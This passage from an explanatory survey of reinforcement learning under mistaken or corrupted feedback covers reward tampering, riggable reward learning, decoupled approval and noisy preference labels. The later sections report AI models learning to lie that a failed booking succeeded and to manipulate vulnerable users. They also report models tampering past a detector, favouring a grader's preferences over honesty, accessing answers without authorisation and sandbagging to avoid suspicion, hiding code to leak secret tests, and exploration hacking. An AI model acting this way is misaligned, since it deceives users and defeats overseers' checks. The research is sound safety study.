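A program that knows how often the trainer approves right actions (t) and wrong actions (u) can correct the approval signal by subtracting u and dividing by t − u. With t = 0.9 and u = 0.3, an approval changes from 1 to 1.17 and a disapproval from 0 to −0.5. Right actions then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect trainer. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes several corrections of this kind and applies the idea to an automated judge that decides whether a program has completed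 a task on a computer. The correction removes the bias but not the randomness, and when t − u is small, dividing by it makes the random errors larger.

### Giving approval less weight

The simplest remedy is to give the trainer less influence, but the best amount depends on how accurate she is. In Pac-Man, Griffith and colleagues added the trainer's approval to the scores the program uses to choose its actions. A human reward of 1,000 sped up learning when 80% of the feedback was correct. When only 55% was correct, the same reward made the program learn far more slowly than without a trainer, and ignoring the feedback worked best.

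*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) similarly found in experiments that advice right 95% of the time worked almost as well as perfect advice, but advice right 80% of the time worked only about as well as no advice. It proposes a setting called learner obedience, which makes the program ignore some of the advice. This limits damage from bad advice but also wastes some good advice.

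The methods also differ in how sensitive they are to mistakes, and the results are mixed. Yu and colleagues found that using feedback only to choose actions generally worked better than changing the reward, but was much worse when the feedback was often wrong. They therefore had the program switch between the four methods according to how much task reward each earned. This worked best with human trainers in Pac-Man. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) concluded that researchers still did not know which approach is least sensitive to the quality of feedback.

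*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses changing standards by using a trainer's scores only to compare behaviour within a short period, when her standards have had little time to change. The resulting comparison labels can have errors of their own. *Pref-GUIDE* also combines the judgements of several trainers. If three trainers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Combining judgements doesn't help when the trainers share a misconception.

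### Correcting behaviour between rounds

A trainer who misjudges single actions may still recognise bad behaviour in a longer stretch. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes ITERS, a method that uses this idea. After each round of training, the user watches some of the program's highest-scoring episodes, marks any stretch of bad behaviour and explains what is wrong. The explanation can name a feature of the state, a sequence of actions or a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".

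ITERS makes 10,000 variations of each stretch of behaviour the user marks, keeping whatever the user named and randomising the rest. It trains a neural network on these variations to predict how often the user has marked such behaviour. In the next round, it gives the program a penalty proportional to that prediction, so the penalty grows if the user marks the same behaviour again.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks with a faulty task reward. In a small grid, the reward penalised stepping forward but not turning, so the program turned on the spot and never reached the goal. With its penalty set to the best strength, ITERS performed almost as well as a program trained on the correct reward after an average of 3 marks in the grid and about 4 in a stock-ordering task. A motorway driving task, where the unwanted lane changes could happen in many ways, took about 123. The best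 strength differed between tasks, and Gajcin and colleagues found it by trial and error.

These tests used a wrong reward and a simulated user who never made mistakes. ITERS has no step for withdrawing a mark or lowering the recorded number of marks. A user who marks good behaviour by mistake, or gives the wrong explanation for a correct mark, therefore adds 10,000 misleading examples that the network trains on in every later round.

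## Learners that influence the feedback they are trained on

A human trainer's mistakes are usually unrelated to the program's goal, but a program's own actions can also cause errors in its feedback. If an action makes the observed reward higher than the behaviour deserves, a program trained to maximise that reward learns to take the action more often, so training makes the error more frequent.

### True reward and observed reward

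Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. To describe such cases, they add a fault to the ordinary Markov decision process and call the result a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. It has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, and three further parts:

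- a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s, which is the task reward
- a corruption function C_s for each state, which can change that reward
- an observed reward R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), which is all the learner receives.

C_s turns every reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged in uncorrupted states. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a learner gets than one that knew the true rewards from the start.

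By their no-free-lunch theorem, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner when any true reward and any corruption function are possible. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) instead of Ṙ(s) and the corruption function undoes the reversal. The learner therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves identically. If it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in one world, it earns t − G in the other.

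Let M be the highest total anyone could earn in the first world and m the lowest. The best possible total in the mirror world is then t − m. Adding the learner's regrets in the two worlds gives

(M − G) + [(t − m) − (t − G)] = M − m.

At least one of the two regrets is therefore (M − m)/2 or more. So avoiding the shower is no safer for the robot than standing in it, because if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the false one.

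### Why a careful learner can still fail

The theorem allows every kind of corruption, so Everitt and colleagues also considered much easier problems, in which only a few states are corrupt, most states have a fairly high reward, and the learner can reach any state and stay there. They compared a learner that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian one, which assigns probabilities to the possible worlds, updates them from its observations, and maximises the expected *true* reward. The Bayesian learner treats the observed reward only as evidence, so it has no incentive to inflate that reward. Even in these easier problems, both learners could do almost as badly as possible.

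Suppose a robot can live in any of ten rooms, whose observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At most two rooms have corrupt rewards, and the robot is given this limit. If it assigns corruption a low probability, it settles in the room with an observed reward of 1. But the true reward there may be 0.1, and the true reward in the room that shows 0.1 may be 1. This would require only two corrupt rooms, and the robot would observe the same rewards as if none were corrupt. It would then get 0.9 less per step than it could, forever, and more visits wouldn't help because each room always gives the same reading.

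A robot with different initial beliefs might prefer another room, but a similar swap would defeat it too. This is a worst-case result, and a Bayesian learner with accurate initial beliefs will do well on average. However, the worst case is plausible for a learner that searches for high readings, because such a search finds faults that produce very high readings.

### Checking one state's reward from another

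In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns a room's reward only while it is in that room, so it never gets evidence that a false reading is wrong. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which lets the learner receive information about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

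They proved that a learner can find every true reward if, for each state, it can observe the reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If two rooms are corrupt, reports from five rooms are enough, because at least three are correct and a majority vote finds the true value.

This assumes that corruption depends on where the learner is when it receives the report, as with a faulty sensor. If the person in the kitchen is wrong about showers, she will be wrong about them in every room, so the vote gives the wrong answer. Learning from a supervisor's actions, as in inverse reinforcement learning, only partly meets the conditions, because those actions mostly reveal the value of states a few moves away. Careful evaluation in a laboratory can meet the conditions if the laboratory is a safe state.

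### Choosing at random among good options

When no such cross-checking is possible, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, an idea from earlier work by Jessica Taylor. The learner picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there. In the ten-room example, a threshold of 0.55 leaves the five rooms showing 0.6 to 1. If the readings are all correct, the robot averages 0.8, compared with 1 if it always chose the room with the highest reading. If the room showing 1 is really worth 0.1, it averages 0.62 instead of 0.1.

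The general guarantee assumes that high rewards are common, so that at least a share 1 − δ of all N states reaches the threshold. The chance of picking one of the q corrupt states is then at most q/((1 − δ)N), and the average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which guarantees a reward of at least (1 − √(q/N))² per step. If one state in a thousand is corrupt (q/N = 0.001), the learner gets at least about 0.94 per step.

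Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, between one and four goal squares were worth 0.9, and empty squares were worth 0.1. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns a table of action values, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square and averaged at most 0.03 in true reward. With four goal squares, the quantilising learner averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. This is close to the 0.72 expected from choosing evenly among the four goal squares and the corrupt one.

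With a single goal, it averaged only 0.05 at the threshold the formula recommends, and 0.38 at a lower one. The guarantee of 0.64 doesn't apply because almost every square had a low reward. Like BiPaRS and BARFI, this remedy is weakest when rewards are rare.

### Learning a reward while acting on it

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the true reward is fixed and the learner misreads it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that is still finding out which reward it should maximise, and whose actions can affect the answer.

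In one example, a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor can ask either the mother or the father, and will adopt the career recommended by the first parent to answer. The banker's reward function, R_B, is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's, R_D, yields 1. Whether this process counts as learning depends on what the parents would say.

If both parents would give the same answer, that answer is fixed before the learner asks either one. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable* because the environment alone determines the reward, and the learner's actions only provide evidence about it.

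Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue and follows the answer. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing whom to ask. This learning process is *riggable*, meaning that the learner's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn.

Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Asking either parent then leads to R_B or R_D with equal probability, so the child can't change the expected result by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *unriggable*. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the result depends on whom the child asks.

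Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead a program to do the opposite of what was intended. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays chess as white or black, and the program is meant to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the program is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap.

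### Losing under every candidate reward

A riggable process can lead the learner to choose an action that is worse whichever reward is right. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", and asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1.

| Action | Return under R_B | Return under R_D | Return under the reward it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
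| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father earns 1 more reward than asking the mother under both reward functions. But the learner scores each action with the reward function that results from it, so it compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father. It therefore asks the mother, giving up 1 reward to be scored by an easier function.

Armstrong and colleagues proved that a learner maximising its expected return never makes such a sacrifice if the process is unriggable. They also proved that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions. A particular riggable process may therefore be harmless with its current reward functions, much as a shaping reward that does not come from a potential may be harmless in a particular task.

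### Fixing the reward by what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues base their remedy on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a program must maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The program can write the reward itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that *would have been* written had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't help it.

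In general, the designer picks a default policy and defines the correct reward as the one the learning process would have produced under that policy. The learner can follow any policy, and its actions can provide evidence about this reward but can't change it.

A test of the idea used Q-learning on a small grid. The father stood one square west of the learner, the mother two squares east, the money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, reaching the money gave 10 under R_B, and reaching the stethoscope gave 1 under R_D. A learner that asked nobody was judged by the average of R_B and R_D. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer defined the correct reward. The table gives the value of each learner's best policy.

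| What the parents would say | Standard learner, by its own reward | Standard learner, by the correct reward | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer from both, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the counterfactual learner went straight to the money. The standard learner first went to ask the mother, even though her answer never varied, because only asking made R_B its reward. In the second case, the standard learner avoided both parents and took the money, because asking either parent would have replaced its average reward with R_D, which was lower. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer, and earned nothing when he and the mother disagreed.

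The mother's answer counts as correct by definition in these scores, so the standard learner could at best match the counterfactual learner. The experiment illustrates how the errors arise, but it can't show that the default policy was a good choice. If the designers had chosen a walk to the father as the default, the counterfactual learner would have followed his advice just as closely.

The construction also has a serious drawback. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify the reward while the learner is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Removing the learner's influence therefore removes the chance to correct a mistake later, so the designer has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely in advance.

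Freezing the reward early can be harmful when people's preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob rates the first one −100, but once he believes the theories he rates each further one 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has more than two steps. Judging every step by Bob's initial preferences prevents this. But if Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewarded undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best policy.

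### Asking about an action the learner did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents *decoupled approval*, a remedy meant to work with ordinary training algorithms. Like TAMER, it uses a supervisor's approval of single actions. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, the *query*. The supervisor's response changes only the probability of the query.

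Suppose a robot can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever approval the robot receives next. At first the robot does each half the time.

- If the feedback concerns the action the robot carried out, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so the robot learns to press the button.
- If the feedback concerns a separate query, the extra 10 arrives half the time whichever action the query names. Queries about working then earn 1 + 5 = 6 on average and queries about the button earn 0 + 5 = 5, so the robot learns to work.

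The proof for policy-gradient methods follows the same reasoning. Let d(k) be the true approval of query k, and c the error caused by the action the robot carried out. The average update is the average of (d(k) + c) × ∇log π(k), where ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. Because the robot draws the two actions independently, this splits into

average of d(k)∇log π(k) + (average of c) × (average of ∇log π(k)).

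The last average is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. On average, the robot therefore receives the same update as it would with uncorrupted approval, and the error only adds noise.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the program collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, so the program can change it by pushing or throwing them. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point, and they defined return as the true reward from apples.

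| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the program could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

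Most of the reduction in tampering came from the approval methods alone. They consider only the next response, so the program gains nothing by walking across the room to reach the blocks. It tampered only when it came across them on its way to the apples. Adding decoupling cut the remaining tampering by half or more.

The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate standard program. A program trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. A detector that works well on existing behaviour can therefore fail once it becomes part of the training reward.

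The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people, and most of the results average only two training runs. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions whose consequences she never sees. The theorem assumes that the error is the same for every query, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real situations. That assumption fails if an action raises the approval of that same action, for example by persuading the supervisor that persuasion is good.

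In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) further developed the combination of short-sighted optimisation and far-sighted approval as a way to reduce multi-step reward hacking. They tested it on writing software and its tests, on loan applications and in grid worlds.

### Influence without planning

Armstrong and colleagues' learner predicts how its actions will affect its reward and uses those predictions to plan. Training can produce the same behaviour without these predictions, because an update makes an action more likely whenever high reward follows it, regardless of why the reward was high.

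*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) showed this with two small language models that answered a question and then graded their own answer between 0 and 1. When the grade was the reward, a 1 always gave a higher reward than an honest grade. After at most 500 rounds of simple policy-gradient training to write summaries, Llama-3.1-8B had an average reward of about 0.95 and an accuracy of about 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when it was trained on an external score instead.

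In a third version, the model still graded itself, but its grade didn't affect the reward. It overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate grades but didn't correct the model's existing overconfidence.

People's feedback is harder to separate from the behaviour they are judging. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval and disapproval from simulated users, in conversations where the model replied once or twice. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking system failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

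This goes beyond the better-known tendency of user ratings to favour agreement, and neither of Uesato and colleagues' ideas would obviously prevent it. The lie is rewarded within one reply, so a short horizon doesn't help. Decoupling doesn't help either, because a user who can't see that the booking failed would approve of the lie even if the model only proposed it and never sent it.

Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users were likely to approve when it encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while behaving well with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training.

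Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking claims, but the trained model began to talk users out of travelling instead. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful therapy advice. All the users were simulated, so these results show what training can produce from exploitable feedback, but not how often real users give such feedback.

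When Williams and colleagues let the model reason privately before replying, it sometimes described manipulating users, nearly always for the users' own good. The team did not take this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### Whether current models reason about their feedback

By 2026, there was stronger evidence that some models base their behaviour on what they believe earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. A model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers want when the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs so that the grader's rewards and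 the developers' wishes conflicted.

Researchers trained one copy of each saved model on thousands of invented documents in which a grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

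| Point in training | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding tests, the later models also followed the grader's supposed preferences on programming style more closely on average, though the trend varied from test to test. The gap is better evidence than written reasoning because the two copies differed only in which preferences the documents assigned to whom. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why written reasoning is hard to interpret. It reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks made models exploit flawed task specifications more, but could not establish whether the trained models thought more about such exploits or only wrote down more of their thinking.

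The late o3 model appeared to act on guesses about what its grader would prefer, without planning to change the feedback it received, for example by choosing its grader. Højmark and colleagues also review cases that come closer to planned influence. In one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

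A model could also influence its training by avoiding certain actions, so that they never earn a reward and never become more likely. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about doing this when they have enough information about their training.

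## Reward models fitted to wrong preference labels

People can't judge every answer a language model writes during training, so developers collect a limited number of comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers, and fit a reward model to them. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores in place of the task reward. If wrong comparisons have distorted those scores, training has no correct reward to offset the error.

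### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the *sigmoid* function. Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players predicting how often the stronger one wins.

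To fit the scores, for each comparison a program computes the probability p of the annotator's choice under the current scores and adjusts the network to reduce −log p. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy to raise the score.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train programs on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips while the policy and reward model were training. The score of a clip was the sum of its predicted rewards. On most robot tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward.

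### How hard a wrong label pulls

Suppose the reward model already rates the better of two answers 2 points higher. It then assigns a probability of 0.88 to a correct label and 0.12 to a reversed one. Each label shifts the score difference with a strength of 1 minus its predicted probability. A correct label therefore raises the difference with a strength of 0.12, while a reversed label lowers it with a strength of 0.88, enough to cancel about seven correct labels.

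This makes sense when the labels are right, because a surprising label then shows where the reward model's scores are wrong. But a wrong label does the most harm where the reward model was most accurate.

Christiano and colleagues reduced the effect of wrong labels by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the predicted probability of a label from p to 0.9p + 0.05, which never falls below 5%. For a reversed label on a reward difference of 2, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference then has a magnitude of 0.60. On a difference of 6, the magnitude is only 0.04, compared with almost 1 without the assumption.

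### Random and systematic reversals

If annotators reverse labels at random, the reward model underestimates differences in reward. Suppose people prefer A to B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.94. If annotators flip 20% of the labels, A wins 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the comparisons, and the fitted difference falls to 1.21. As with mistaken approval, the order stays correct as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

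Even so, the best policy can change, because large differences in reward shrink more than small ones. Suppose annotators compare every answer with the same standard answer, which scores 0. Half of the answers written in a bold style each beat the standard answer 95% of the time, and the other half are only as good as the standard. Every answer written in a cautious style beats it 78% of the time. With correct labels, the average rewards are 1.47 for the bold style and 1.27 for the cautious style. With 20% of the labels flipped, they are 0.60 and 0.70, so the policy learns the cautious style.

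*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured how much wrong labels shrink reward differences by randomly swapping labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of dialogue comparisons. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward difference for one reward model, while a larger one required 33%. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on pairs of answers by only 0.9 percentage points, so a routine accuracy check would probably miss the damage. The correlation between length and reward also rose with label noise, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

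Systematic mistakes can reverse a preference even when they are rare overall, as with the trainer who was always wrong at one junction. Suppose the worse answer sounds more confident in 5% of comparisons, and annotators reverse 80% of the labels in that group. Only 4% of all labels are then wrong, but the better answer wins 23% of the comparisons in that group instead of 95%. A reward model that can distinguish these comparisons from the rest learns a reward difference of −1.21 for them.

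In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), human annotators mislabelled 5–10% of the comparisons. When a simulated annotator made random mistakes at that rate, performance fell little in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare.

The annotators also shaped the reward, although they were told to judge only the outcome. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the program became passive. Ibarz and colleagues found that such preferences created "reward pits", which trapped the program in repetitive behaviour.

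Shaping by annotators can also help. In the 2017 experiments, contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars in the racing game Enduro, and the program did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's score. This helpful hint became part of the reward model in the same way as the harmful one, and nothing in the comparisons distinguishes the two.

### Giving each comparison its own error term

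Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed R3M, a method that tries to identify the wrong labels during fitting. It gives each comparison i an error term δᵢ and predicts the annotator's choice with probability

σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + δᵢ).

A large error term δᵢ can explain a label that contradicts the scores, so the scores change less to fit it. Without a restriction, these terms could explain every label and the reward model would learn nothing. The method therefore adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for each comparison, which keeps many of the terms at zero.

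For given scores, the best error term is

δᵢ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (r_chosen − r_rejected), 0).

If λ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so a comparison gets an error term δ only when the scores contradict its label. If the scores differ by 2 and the label is reversed, δ is 2 and the label's pull on the scores falls from 0.88 to 0.5. In general, a label's pull cannot exceed λ.

In the example where 77% of the labels favour the better answer, ordinary fitting gives a reward difference of 1.21. R3M with λ = 0.5 gives 1.74, which is closer to the true 2.94. But if a systematic mistake makes 77% of the labels favour the *worse* answer, ordinary fitting gives −1.21 and R3M gives −1.74. R3M treats the correct minority of labels as errors, which makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer than ordinary fitting does.

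Bukharin and colleagues proved an error bound for a simplified setting with a finite table of k prompt–answer pairs, one decision per episode, and limits on the size of the rewards and errors. With n comparisons, s of them wrongly labeled, the squared error in the learned rewards is at most of the order of (s + k)/n. The error approaches zero as n grows if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than n, but if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, such as 10%, the bound levels off above zero.

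The guarantee also doesn't show that the error terms help. The theorem sets their penalty so high that increasing any term always raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, so every δᵢ is zero and R3M becomes ordinary fitting. The evidence for the error terms therefore comes only from the experiments, which used lower penalties.

R3M did better than ordinary fitting in 26 of 27 settings on three simulated robots. The labels were generated from the true reward and then corrupted in one of three ways. The hardest test reversed the labels of the pairs that differed most in true reward. The table gives the average return in that test as a share of the return from training on the true reward.

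| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah, ordinary | HalfCheetah, R3M | Ant, ordinary | Ant, R3M | Hopper, ordinary | Hopper, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With a quarter of the labels reversed, R3M still did better, but neither method produced a useful policy. Results varied widely across the ten runs in each setting.

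Bukharin and colleagues then applied R3M to Llama-2 7B, an open language model, using DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared Llama's answers from before and after this training. R3M raised the trained model's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% in dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% in summarisation. Removing suspicious comparisons and training again raised the summarisation rate slightly more, to 62.6%, but took twice the computation.

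R3M gave an error term to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons, which came from HH-RLHF. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF comparisons are noisy. Figures this far apart must measure different things, so a designer can't use either as a simple count of wrong labels.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features such as answer length to estimate the probability that each label is reversed. When mistakes depend on the content of a comparison, these separate estimates are more suitable than a single error rate for all labels.

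### Estimating errors in numerical rewards

In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) studied learners whose numerical reward at each step is sometimes randomly altered. Their method divides the range of rewards into intervals and trains a classifier to predict which interval the observed reward will fall into after a given move. It assumes that the most likely interval contains the true reward and shifts the observed reward into that interval.

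For example, suppose a move has a true reward of 7.3, but the learner sometimes observes 2.3. With intervals of length 1, the classifier learns that rewards between 7 and 8 are the most common for this move. The method then shifts the observed 2.3 up by five intervals, back to 7.3.

This can work even when most rewards are wrong, provided that the errors are spread out. In the experiments, up to 70% of the rewards were moved to another interval at random. At 70%, with ten intervals, the correct one still holds 30% of the observations, and each of the others holds about 8%. The method had the highest return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 combinations of robot task and error pattern, compared with 11 for the best earlier method.

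A learner's first good rewards are also rare and can look like errors, so Chen and colleagues trained the classifier with a loss that grows with the distance between the predicted and observed intervals. On HalfCheetah, this raised the average return from 852 to 2,127.

Taking the most common score works only if the errors vary from one observation to the next. A reward model that has learned a wrong preference gives the same answer the same wrong score every time, so the most common score is also wrong.

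### Limiting the pull of extreme scores

Reward models can overrate answers unlike those in their training data. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can then dominate the score.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed limiting how much the policy can gain from extreme scores. Their method, PAR (Preference As Reward), generates a reference answer to the same prompt and trains the policy on

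σ(r − r_ref),

where r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref the score of the reference answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's answer. Raising the score from 0 to 2 points above the reference increases the reward by 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88. Raising it from 4 to 6 increases the reward by less than 0.02. Although the paper calls this shaping, PAR transforms a learned reward, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply.

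They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each model's answers with the starting model's. The starting model scores 50. The last column uses the saved version of each model that did best on separate test prompts.

| Reward used in training | After one pass through the data | Best saved version |
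|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Score from combined reward models | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 69.4 |

Training on the raw score produced a model as good as PAR's best partway through, but further training ruined it. PAR made the choice of when to stop training less important. It also kept working through a second pass, when the two other remedies in the table began to fail. A designer with a reliable separate test could instead use the raw score and stop training early, with much the same result.

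PAR reduces the extra reward for extreme scores, but it cannot correct a wrong preference. The sigmoid always rises with the score, so if the reward model scores a false answer above a true one, the false answer still gets more reward.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Most training of this kind also includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the policy maximises

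average score − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's answers. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a true and a false answer with equal probability, and the reward model wrongly scores the false one 2 points higher. The trained policy then gives the false answer 88% of the time with β = 1 and 62% of the time with β = 4.

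No value of β brings the share of false answers below the starting 50%, because the penalty limits how far a wrong score can shift the policy but contains no information about which answer is true. The penalty also limits the benefit of correct scores. If the reward model had favoured the true answer by 2 points, raising β from 1 to 4 would have cut the share of true answers from 88% to 62%.

By the same formula, if random label errors halve every difference in score while the penalty stays fixed, the effect is the same as doubling β. The policy stays closer to the starting model and learns less from the comparisons.

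The penalty is most useful when the reward model's scores are reliable near the starting model and less reliable farther away. Fu and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 in experiments with Gemma2-2B. The policy received lower scores from the reward model, but a judge model chose its answers more often.

### Freezing the reward model or updating it

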